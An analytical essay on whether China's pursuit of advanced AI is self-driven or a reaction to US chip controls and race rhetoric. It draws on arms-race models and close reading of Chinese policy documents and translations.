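# Would China Race for Advanced AI Whatever the United States Did?

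## The dispute and the background it needs

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of wealth and power. American companies are ahead. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the American lead over the best Chinese models at several months or more. Since October 2022, the US government has used export controls, rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it, to keep the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them from Chinese buyers. Those chips supply compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models.

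China published a national AI plan in 2017, five years before those chip controls, and its AI effort has grown a great deal since. Some of that effort comes from China's own drive and would exist whatever the United States did, while the rest is a reaction that rises or falls with American conduct. How much of the effort is drive and how much is reaction is a factual question, and American strategists have built plans on answers they mostly assume.

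### Lead first, share later

Many of these plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In a lead-then-share strategy, one country or coalition secures an AI lead, then uses it to offer others a settlement or a share of the benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the clearest statement of this strategy in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so that a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the American edge over Iraq in the Gulf War. He thinks a treaty signed while the race is close would not hold, because either side could gain too much by breaking it. He therefore argues that the democracies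 should build a lead of about two years and spend part of it on safety. Once it is clear that they will win, he says, they should offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules.

Other versions have different terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a June 2026 essay that a coalition of democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. He would admit any country that meets the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. In its paper, Anthropic seeks a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it treats as a precondition for favourable terms with authoritarian states. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, place such plans within a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the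 first to build superintelligence can overpower everyone else. They add that the doctrine's adherents do not confidently predict a democratic victory and want to hurry because they see China as a serious contender.

According to the spiral critique, seeking such a lead makes rivals feel threatened and drives them to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out the full argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public conduct to suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence. But they think China may feel compelled to start if the American talk of a race takes hold. The United States could then lose the race, stumble into a war, or win and find that nobody controls the superintelligence. They also doubt the last step of Aschenbrenner's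 argument, because he seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, starts from the payoffs that advocates of racing assume. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races. Their argument against racing therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely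 to race, which would lower a country's payoff from 3 to 1. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever it does, and the dispute is over whether China is such a rival.

### The security dilemma and two models of a rival

The mechanism behind the spiral critique is what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. Robert Jervis, who did most to develop the idea, traced it in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to the lack of any authority above states. Good intentions do not remove the problem because, as Jervis explained in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, a government that is sure of its rival's peaceful aims today cannot rule out that the rival will turn aggressive later, and cannot guarantee its own future conduct either. The 1978 article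 lists conditions that make cooperation more likely. Two of them are that a state loses little if others exploit its restraint and that it gains little by exploiting theirs. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will think that AI meets neither condition.

Jervis contrasted two accounts of rivalry in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive, assumes the other side knows this too, and so takes the other's arming as proof of hostility. Threats make the rivalry worse, and reassurance can ease it. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation, since it shows how rational states with compatible goals can still end up at war. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand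 and looks for weakness. Its leaders press on when they doubt their opponent's strength or resolve, and concessions encourage them.

Suppose the United States slowed its most advanced AI work, eased its chip controls and stopped describing AI as a race. The spiral model predicts that Chinese leaders would feel safer and would cut back once they believed the change was real. The deterrence model predicts that they would carry on or speed up, because they would now think they could win. Aschenbrenner's deal fits the deterrence model, since China would negotiate because it knew it could not win.

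Jervis's models do not cover every possibility. China may want AI chiefly to raise productivity at home, in which case American restraint would have little effect on its plans. An American official who saw China continue despite that restraint could easily mistake economic policy for ambition.

### Four activities that go by the name of racing

By "the AI race", most American writers mean the race to build AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a state is racing to AGI if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to get there before others. Under that definition, a government could spend enormous sums on AI without racing.

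China's AI+ initiative aims to spread AI through industry, services and government. This work has no end point, and cheap models are often good enough for it. A Chinese factory that saves labour with AI keeps the saving whether or not an American factory does the same. China's effort to make its own chips is part of indigenization, the replacement of foreign technology with Chinese technology. Here American conduct does affect China directly, because the United States can cut off the foreign supply. Military AI is competitive by nature, since the worth of a weapon depends on what the other side has. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists regard what they call "intelligentization" as the way to catch up with the US armed forces and eventually surpass them.

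China may race in one of these and not in another. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) finds Chinese developers competing hard on efficiency, on adoption, and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. They talk less than Americans do about AGI as a turning point in history, although the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba are exceptions. However, evidence can be hard to assign to one race. An outsider who sees only a data centre full of Huawei chips cannot tell whether it serves a bid for AGI, a factory programme, the domestic chip industry or the army.

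Different people also decide on these activities. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body under Xi Jinping, sets the priorities. It contributed to the 2024 resolution on reform, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke (2025), in The Wire China, describe as a manifesto for meeting development goals and overcoming technological chokepoints. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns priorities into programmes such as the 2017 plan and the AI+ initiative. Ministries handle investment planning, industrial policy and research, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and public AI services. Provinces and cities offer subsidies, land and computing centres, and compete with one another for companies. The companies choose which models and chips to build, and the armed forces answer to a separate military commission. An American measure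 may alarm some of these people and not others, because a mayor trying to attract a chip plant has different concerns from a general ordering drones.

### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, devised a simple equation for arms races in the 1930s. Applied here, it gives the rate at which Chinese effort changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Chinese effort is x and US effort is y. The coefficient k measures how strongly China reacts to US effort, a measures how strongly cost holds Chinese effort back as it grows, and g is China's own drive, apart from its reaction to the US. Chinese effort settles at x = (ky + g)/a, where its rate of change is zero.

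If a is 1 and US effort is 100, in arbitrary units, a reactive China with k = 0.5 and g = 30 settles at an effort of 50 + 30 = 80. A self-driven China with k = 0.1 and g = 70 also settles at 10 + 70 = 80. Someone counting chips, engineers and spending could tell the two apart only if US effort changed.

| | k | g | Chinese effort if y = 100 | if y = 50 | if y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive China | 0.5 | 30 | 80 | 55 | 30 |
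| Self-driven China | 0.1 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 70 |

So the level of Chinese effort cannot resolve the dispute, but how that effort responds to a change in American effort can. When y changes, the settling point moves by k/a times that change, whatever the value of g. The difference between a reactive and a self-driven China takes time to appear, though. One unit of time after the United States halves its effort, the reactive China has fallen only to about 64 and the self-driven China to about 77. With rough data, an observer who looked early might see no difference.

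Richardson wrote a matching equation for the other side. If the United States reacts to China with strength l and has a drag of b, the two efforts level off when ab is larger than kl and grow without limit when kl is larger. With both drags at 1, even the reactive China above would produce a runaway race only if l were greater than 2, meaning that the United States answered each unit of Chinese effort with more than two of its own. A critic of American strategy need not claim that the race would run away, because any k well above zero means that US effort increases Chinese effort. On the deterrence model, k could even be negative, with American strength discouraging Chinese effort.

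The equation is too simple because it treats effort as reversible, when chip factories and trained engineers remain after a threat recedes. China might therefore react strongly to new restrictions but hardly at all to their removal. A programme that began as a reaction can also acquire budgets, employees and local patrons that would sustain it without any American threat, at which point it belongs in g.

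It also combines quite different American actions in y, such as building better models and denying chips to China. Denying chips gives China a stronger motive but also makes each advance more expensive. Suppose new controls raised the reactive China's ky from 50 to 60 and its drag from 1 to 1.25. Its effort would fall from 80 to 72, even though its leaders felt more threatened.

The value of k also does not show whether China is acting from fear or imitation. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders, like American ones, to recognize the importance of AGI as they watch AI capabilities and revenues rise rapidly. Because the United States leads the field, they would be reacting to American progress, but not to American hostility. Only slower American progress, not gentler language, would prevent that reaction.

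### Four positions

Those who say that China would race anyway think g is large and k is small. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that advocates of racing make this claim more often than they defend a race that America itself would trigger. Aschenbrenner proposes to "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese AGI effort, which is a planning rule rather than a finding. Anthropic offers as evidence that the industrial strategy Made in China 2025 and the national chip investment fund both began years before the export controls. The dates show that China had its own drive to develop chips, but not how much the controls later added to it, and they are little evidence about AGI. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and lobbies for tighter controls.

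The view that China was provoked makes k the larger part. People who hold this view about AGI more often present it as a forecast than as an account of what has already happened. The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the plan for a democratic coalition in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), warning that Western pursuit of AGI "virtually guarantees that China will too". Contributors to Lawfare, a national security publication, argue that racing ahead often speeds up competitors because they copy, distil and reverse-engineer the leader's work. American progress could help China in this way even if it frightened no one in Beijing. Chips are a better case than AGI for a claim about what has already happened, because the restrictions on chips are in place and China has had years to respond.

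Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke hold that China is not racing to AGI. In September 2025, they reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They see the race as one between American companies. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* lists several analysts with a related view, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He and Selina Xu say the United States is preoccupied with AGI while China puts near-term applications first. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, object that China has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, they have described how hard China is pursuing AGI, not how it would respond to pressure. Rendall and colleagues could agree that China is not racing and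 still argue that Washington might make it start.

Finally, China's own ambitions and its reactions to the United States may reinforce each other. Brookings attributes the shape of Chinese AI to both US chip controls, which make compute scarce and efficiency valuable, and Beijing's policy of spreading AI through factories and services. Mateusz thinks the Communist Party already wants broad AI capacity and might answer an American crash programme with one of its own. This position is the hardest to refute, since almost nobody would deny that China has some of each motive. To use it, a strategist would need to know which Chinese activities respond to which American measures, and by how much.

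## How outsiders infer what Beijing intends

Outsiders cannot observe the Chinese leadership deciding how much to spend on AI, so analysts infer its reasons from what officials, companies and scholars publish and from what the state pays for. Some of this evidence shows the state committing to a course of action, but much of it involves no commitment by anyone.

### Which sources bind the state

The table ranks the main sources by authority, starting with decisions that every official has to act on.

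| Source | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and leaders' speeches | Which subjects officials must take up | The wording is often broad enough to cover almost any project |
| Five-Year Plans and State Council plans | Priorities, and sometimes numerical targets | Many aims have no budget, date or ministry attached |
| Ministry rules and budgets | What a ministry requires or pays for | Old programmes can reappear under new names, and secret ones do not appear |
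| Procurement | What agencies buy and from whom | A purchase seldom reveals its purpose |
| State-media commentary | How the Party wants officials to understand a phrase | A signed article may be an instruction or the author's own lobbying |
| Scholars' articles | Ideas that may reach policymakers | Authors avoid contradicting settled policy, and few have known influence |
| Company statements | What a company wants investors and officials to believe | Ambition attracts money whether or not it is sincere |
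| Interviews and unofficial dialogues | Doubts that people will not publish | Participants are few, and some come to reassure foreigners |

The most authoritative documents tend to be the least precise. Five-Year Plans shape officials' incentives, budgets and regulation for years, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains. The current one, the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), runs to 2030. Ben Murphy of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, finds many aspirations in the plan but few specifics. Experts also disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", while Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, sees AI as the plan's "organizing logic" for transforming industry. Counting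 mentions of AI does not help much either, since Martin Chorzempa, in the same collection, finds 52 and Concordia AI finds 30.

Numerical targets are easier to follow. In its AI+ policy, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the State Council set targets for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In July 2026, the city of Chongqing published its own plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), with the same 90% target for 2030 and a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core of its AI economy. When a national target appears in a local plan, an outsider can be fairly sure that local officials have taken it as an order.

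Procurement can reveal more about Beijing's intentions than a plan does. According to Charles Sun, also in the DigiChina collection, the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when agencies compare bids. The AI developer Zhipu had already adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because large public contracts in effect required it. This is strong evidence that the state wants Chinese chips in use, but it doesn't show what the state wants them for.

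### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that requires sacrifices a state with other aims would not make. Praise for AGI is not a costly signal, because a government that only wants more productive factories can praise AGI without sacrificing anything.

Suppose an analyst sees a 20% chance that Beijing is making a serious bid for AGI. China's leaders then praise AGI in a speech, which the analyst thinks is 90% likely if there is a bid and 60% likely if there is not. By Bayes' rule, the speech should raise the estimate only to 27%, because such a speech is likely either way. Suppose instead that the state takes several hundred thousand AI chips from their users and gives them to one laboratory. If the analyst thinks this is 30% likely with a bid and 2% likely without one, the estimate should rise from 20% to 79%.

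Heavy spending reveals little about Beijing's intentions when several aims could explain it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate in 2025 between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is racing to build AGI. The believer points to the third round of the national chip fund, worth $47 billion. The sceptic replies that economic or military aims would justify the same spending. The Bank of China's promise of a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years is similarly ambiguous, since the money is meant for robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI.

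The believer also thinks that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if export controls did not stop it. The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused. The total number of chips therefore cannot settle whether China intends to race. Pooling them for one training project would be much stronger evidence that it does, because this would take computing power away from the companies and provinces that the AI+ initiative is supposed to serve. Seeing no such project would be weaker evidence that it does not, since the government might lack the means or be keeping the project secret.

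### Common errors

Some official statements are aimed at foreign audiences. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition", which ChinaTalk's sceptic takes as evidence of restraint and the believer dismisses as diplomacy. A statement's language and audience are a partial test of its sincerity. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, draws mostly on Chinese-language material from local platforms. Many of the speeches had exclusively Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad, and the essay considers it unlikely that they were meant to fool foreigners.

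However, people speaking to a Chinese audience are not necessarily candid. The same essay warns that prominent people generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. They have more freedom before the leadership settles its view. Agreement among Chinese experts is therefore weak evidence once the leadership has taken a position, and open disagreement suggests that the leadership has not yet taken one.

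Slogans cause a different problem, because people who need money stretch them. State-backed laboratories interpret the AI+ initiative creatively to justify AGI research, according to Qian in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. When the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, in April 2023, a broker's note published the same day, *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？*, defined it as machines that think like people and then recommended smart cars, smart homes and smart household appliances to investors. State newspapers also publish authors with interests of their own. In February 2025, Gao Wen called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. His article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, has some official standing because it expounds Xi Jinping's thought. But Gao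 also directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a Huawei partner on the US Entity List, and has reason to stress the field's importance.

Foreign analysts have also lost access to some sources. In 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Analysts there now depend more on plans, speeches and newspapers, which the Party controls closely, and on whatever others choose to translate. Small changes in translation can alter how a policy reads. The English version of the Five-Year Plan in Euclera's *15th Five Year Plan* has China "actively exploring" paths to general AI, but the Chinese text contains no word for "actively". Selection can mislead even when the translation is accurate. A LessWrong post is headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, although the post notes that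 AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

Finally, analysts may expect Chinese labs and officials to use the same terms as Silicon Valley. Qian cites the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025, it described a system that feeds records of its own work back into training, and said that the system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Americans would probably call this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The institute never used that phrase, and presented the work in terms of AI "agency" and the state's adoption targets. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake when a Chinese official uses a phrase that sounds American but means something else by it.

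### A worked case: 通用人工智能

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 combines 通用, "general" or "for general use", with 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". Chinese speakers commonly use it for both artificial general intelligence and general-purpose AI, which have separate names in English. Yan's *论通用人工智能之"通"* distinguishes the two senses, AI that is not confined to one field and AI that resembles human intelligence.

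Specialists use the term 通用人工智能 for both future and existing AI. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) translates it as "artificial general intelligence" and treats it as something beyond today's generative AI. Slides by CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, describe the current 通用人工智能 "industry" and use the market for large language models to illustrate it.

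In April 2023, the Politburo met to discuss the economy and called for attention to developing 通用人工智能, creating an environment for innovation and preventing risks. In the official summary, this sentence follows one about China's advantage in electric vehicles. State media differed on how to translate the term. Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) uses "artificial general intelligence", while CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023) uses "general artificial intelligence". Among foreign media, the Reuters report *China to keep up policy support for economy, focus on demand* (Zhang and Yao, 2023) also uses "general artificial intelligence", while Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post wrote "AGI".

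A couple of months later, People's Daily printed an explanation. According to ChinaTalk, the article referred to the Politburo meeting, contrasted specialized AI with AI that can do many tasks, and described the second kind as being in its "early stages". On this reading, the Politburo had something like ChatGPT in mind. But Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that another state newspaper, the Economic Daily, quoted the Politburo and defined the term more demandingly, as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Someone who had read only one of the articles could have felt sure of the official meaning.

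The follow-up measures were also mixed. Within weeks, the Beijing city government promised subsidized and pooled computing power for teams building large models, and research on reasoning, agents and alternative routes to general AI. Heide saw a clear policy shift towards the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind. The industry ministry did much less. It made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, but ChinaTalk reports that the projects were to have data centres with only 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about 1% of a large American cluster. The ministry also grouped 通用人工智能 with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the Metaverse.

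The term 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, returned in March 2026 in the Five-Year Plan's chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. The chapter encourages work on multimodal AI, agents, robots and swarms, and then calls for China to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside industry-specific ones. The plan uses stronger verbs elsewhere. China is to "fully implement" the AI+ initiative and take extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, but the plan provides only for studying the case for building ultra-large computing clusters.

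Qian concludes that Beijing now means AGI when it writes 通用人工智能. He argues that the drafters treat 通用人工智能 and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, so the two cannot be the same thing. China also had plenty of general-purpose models by 2026 and had little need to explore how to develop them. The technologies named in the plan match those Chinese scientists had proposed as routes to AGI. One of those scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. He thinks an AGI would not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them.

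Another careful reading is that Beijing means versatile AI. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina collection, translates the term as "general-purpose" AI and takes it to describe how people use a system, without any comparison to human intelligence. The neighbouring sentence supports her reading, since 通用 there clearly means "not specific to one industry", the same contrast that People's Daily drew in 2023. She adds that the government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. The April 2025 Politburo session is also consistent with this reading. In CSET's translation of the official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi tells officials to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented" toward applications.

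The first reader's interpretation of the 2026 text is stronger, because exploring a path implies that the goal lies beyond existing models. The 2023 text remains ambiguous. But neither translation makes AGI a high priority. The phrase has no numerical target, deadline or responsible ministry attached, unlike the adoption targets that Chongqing copied. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets "exploring" as a hedge, because the government is not convinced that scaling up current models is the only route. Qian translates the term differently from Costigan but agrees on this point, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is near and decisive.

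Later documents could further clarify Beijing's intentions. The plan calls for a system to evaluate models' capabilities, and the system's standards might define 通用人工智能 by comparison with people or by the range of tasks. If the study of ultra-large clusters leads to construction, reserving a cluster for one laboratory's largest training runs would suggest a serious bid for AGI, whereas renting out its computing power to hospitals and small manufacturers would fit the AI+ initiative. Funding rules that reward officials for progress towards human-level AI would be stronger evidence of such a bid than another mention of AGI in a speech.

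Readers can put the same questions to any later evidence about Beijing's aims:

- Who issued the statement, and does anyone have to obey it?
- How does the Chinese original read, including the sentences on either side?
- Who was the audience, and does the speaker gain money or favour by saying it?
- Has a ministry or province since attached a budget, a deadline or a target?
- Would a government that wanted only better factories, or only its own chips, have done the same?
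- Did the policy begin before the American measure that supposedly caused it, and did its size or direction change afterwards?

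## China's technology ambitions before US restrictions on AI

Chinese governments had been trying to end their dependence on foreign technology for decades before the United States restricted AI chips. People who think China would race anyway rely heavily on this history. Anthropic, for example, points out that the national chip fund predates the export controls. The history shows that the ambition is old, but it is weaker evidence that China would race whatever the United States did, because several of the early programmes were responses to foreign ones.

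### From the 863 Program to Made in China 2025

In March 1986, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, warning against sitting out a new round of high-technology research that included the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, and Eureka, a European research programme. Deng agreed within days. The government committed 10 billion yuan over 15 years to what became the 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter. The money went to fields such as biotechnology, lasers, automation and computing, including work on "intelligent computers" modelled on Japan's Fifth Generation project. So the Chinese state was paying for a form of AI research in the 1980s, but it was following American, European and Japanese examples.

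The State Council made "indigenous innovation" a national slogan in its science plan for 2006 to 2020. The term covers original inventions, new combinations of existing technologies, and improvements to imported technology that Chinese engineers have mastered. The plan said that China could not buy core technologies in fields vital to its economy and security. It aimed to raise research spending from about 1.3% of GDP to 2.5% by 2020 (spending reached 2.4%) and to cut dependence on foreign technology to below 30%. It also set up "megaprojects", including one for core electronics, high-end chips and basic software and another for chip manufacturing.

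In June 2014, China issued separate guidelines for its chip industry. It had spent more than $200 billion on imported chips the year before, about as much as it spent on crude oil. The guidelines called for the industry's sales to grow by more than 20% a year until 2020, for mass production of 14- to 16-nanometre chips by then, and for an internationally advanced industry by 2030. The first national chip fund opened that September and raised 138.7 billion yuan, about $22 billion; later rounds were larger. In May 2015, the State Council added Made in China 2025, a plan that covered ten manufacturing industries but not AI. It called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

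Much of this money achieved little, at least in chipmaking tools. According to The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge*, Chinese toolmakers received only 2.7% of the chip fund's money directly and still had less than 2% of the world market in 2023. China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, was about ten years behind. Although Beijing wanted independence, the chipmakers it subsidized preferred to import tools for as long as they could, because local ones would have lowered their output of usable chips and raised their costs.

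### The 2017 plan

The State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives these targets:

| By | Technical level | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
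| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cites an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for the core industry that year, so meeting the first target would require the industry to grow tenfold in three years. The translators later wrote in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* that they suspected the drafters' figures were educated guesses.

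The plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". It says that the major developed countries are adopting AI strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and concludes that China must seize the initiative and build a "first-mover advantage". It does not name a rival. The next paragraphs concern slowing growth, an ageing population, pollution, public services and social control, including the ability to detect changes in the public's mood early. Most of the plan is about factories, farms, hospitals, courts and consumer devices. A short section on defence calls for closer ties between civilian and military research and for AI that supports command, war-gaming and equipment. Defence is also among the uses of AI planned for 2025 and 2030.

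The plan lists high-end chips among China's weaknesses, but nothing in it suggests that the Chinese government expected to lose access to foreign technology. It encourages Chinese companies to buy foreign companies and invites foreign AI companies to open research centres in China. It also doesn't call for a race to AGI. One of its dozens of research aims is to develop systems that combine people and machines and whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, appears in a list of topics in basic theory, where DigiChina's translators rendered it as "common AI".

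The plan has no overall budget. It created one new AI megaproject and told ministries to use existing funds and research programmes for the rest, including the 2006 chip megaproject. The Ministry of Science and Technology took charge of carrying it out. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains that the state already had a large system of government venture funds, which dated from 2005 and grew by an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018. The plan directed these funds towards AI, and provinces and cities competed to become AI hubs. In December 2017, the industry ministry followed with an action plan to 2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as more immediate guidance with some concrete metrics.

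*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, above the American share of 38%. The government's plan came out more than halfway through 2017, so it can explain only part of that jump. Some of China's own drive to develop AI therefore came from companies seeking profit in a home market that censorship and regulation protected from American competitors.

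If official figures are right, China has met the plan's industry targets early. Estimates of the core AI industry's size in 2020 ranged from about 150 to 300 billion yuan, depending on which companies analysts counted. The industry ministry put it at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times that year's target and above the one for 2030. But "core industry" has no fixed meaning, and officials have reason to count generously. Technical progress has been more uneven. By the early 2020s, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and many in the Party thought China had largely caught up. ChatGPT then showed how far behind China was in language models, which the planners of 2017 had not foreseen. Singer and Sheehan think DeepSeek's R1 model brought China to the frontier in early 2025.

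### "A" centre or "the" centre

The plan's most quoted goal is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030, literally "world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles and seldom marks plurals, so a translator has to choose between "a" and "the", and also between "main" and "major" for 主要. DigiChina's translators chose "the world's primary AI innovation center", which implies a single centre. The Chinese government's English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), has "a global innovation center". China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017) has "one of the major" centres. Caixin Global printed "a major center" in its article and "World Leader" in its headline.

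The modest version is probably the better translation. State media had a motive to sound modest in English, but the plan uses the same word, 主要, for the world's "major developed countries", where it plainly refers to several. However, the disputed sentence also says that Chinese AI should reach "world-leading levels", and elsewhere the plan calls for occupying the technology's "commanding heights". Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) quotes a vice minister who linked the plan to making China "a global leader in science and technology". China was therefore aiming for the top rank, though it did not say that it meant to be there alone.

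English-language accounts dropped that distinction. Mother Jones' *Clickbait For the Day* (2017) quoted a news report about China becoming "the world leader in A.I. by 2030", and Global Trade Alert's *China State Council released plan to nurture artificial intelligence AI industry* (2017) used the phrase "unquestioned world leader". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) that China had announced it would lead the world by 2025, although the plan's goal for that year covers only some technologies.

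According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, cited the goal within months as proof that Americans were falling behind, as did senior military officers and AI entrepreneurs. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, says many Western observers mistook a statement of priorities for a sign that China already led, and called it a Sputnik moment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's release and describes how companies used them. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate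 in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it comes from one side of the dispute, but its chronology still matters. In 2021, a national commission under Schmidt cited China's plans when it called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the controls of October 2022 went further. In Richardson's terms, the plan raised American effort, whatever effect that effort later had on China. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that the 2030 goal still appears in practically every Congressional briefing on Chinese AI. A better translation would not have prevented all this, since the plan did contain passages on defence and the commanding heights. One of DigiChina's translators thought that the plan could portend "surpassing the United States", while another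 called it "not a moonshot".

### Could the early ambition have been a reaction?

Chinese policies that began before the US export controls of October 2022 may still have been reactions to earlier restrictions. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to China through a joint committee, CoCom, from the early Cold War until 1994, and for part of the 1950s they treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union. The United States added sanctions after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Chinese planners were describing the country's experience when they wrote in 2006 that it could not buy core technologies.

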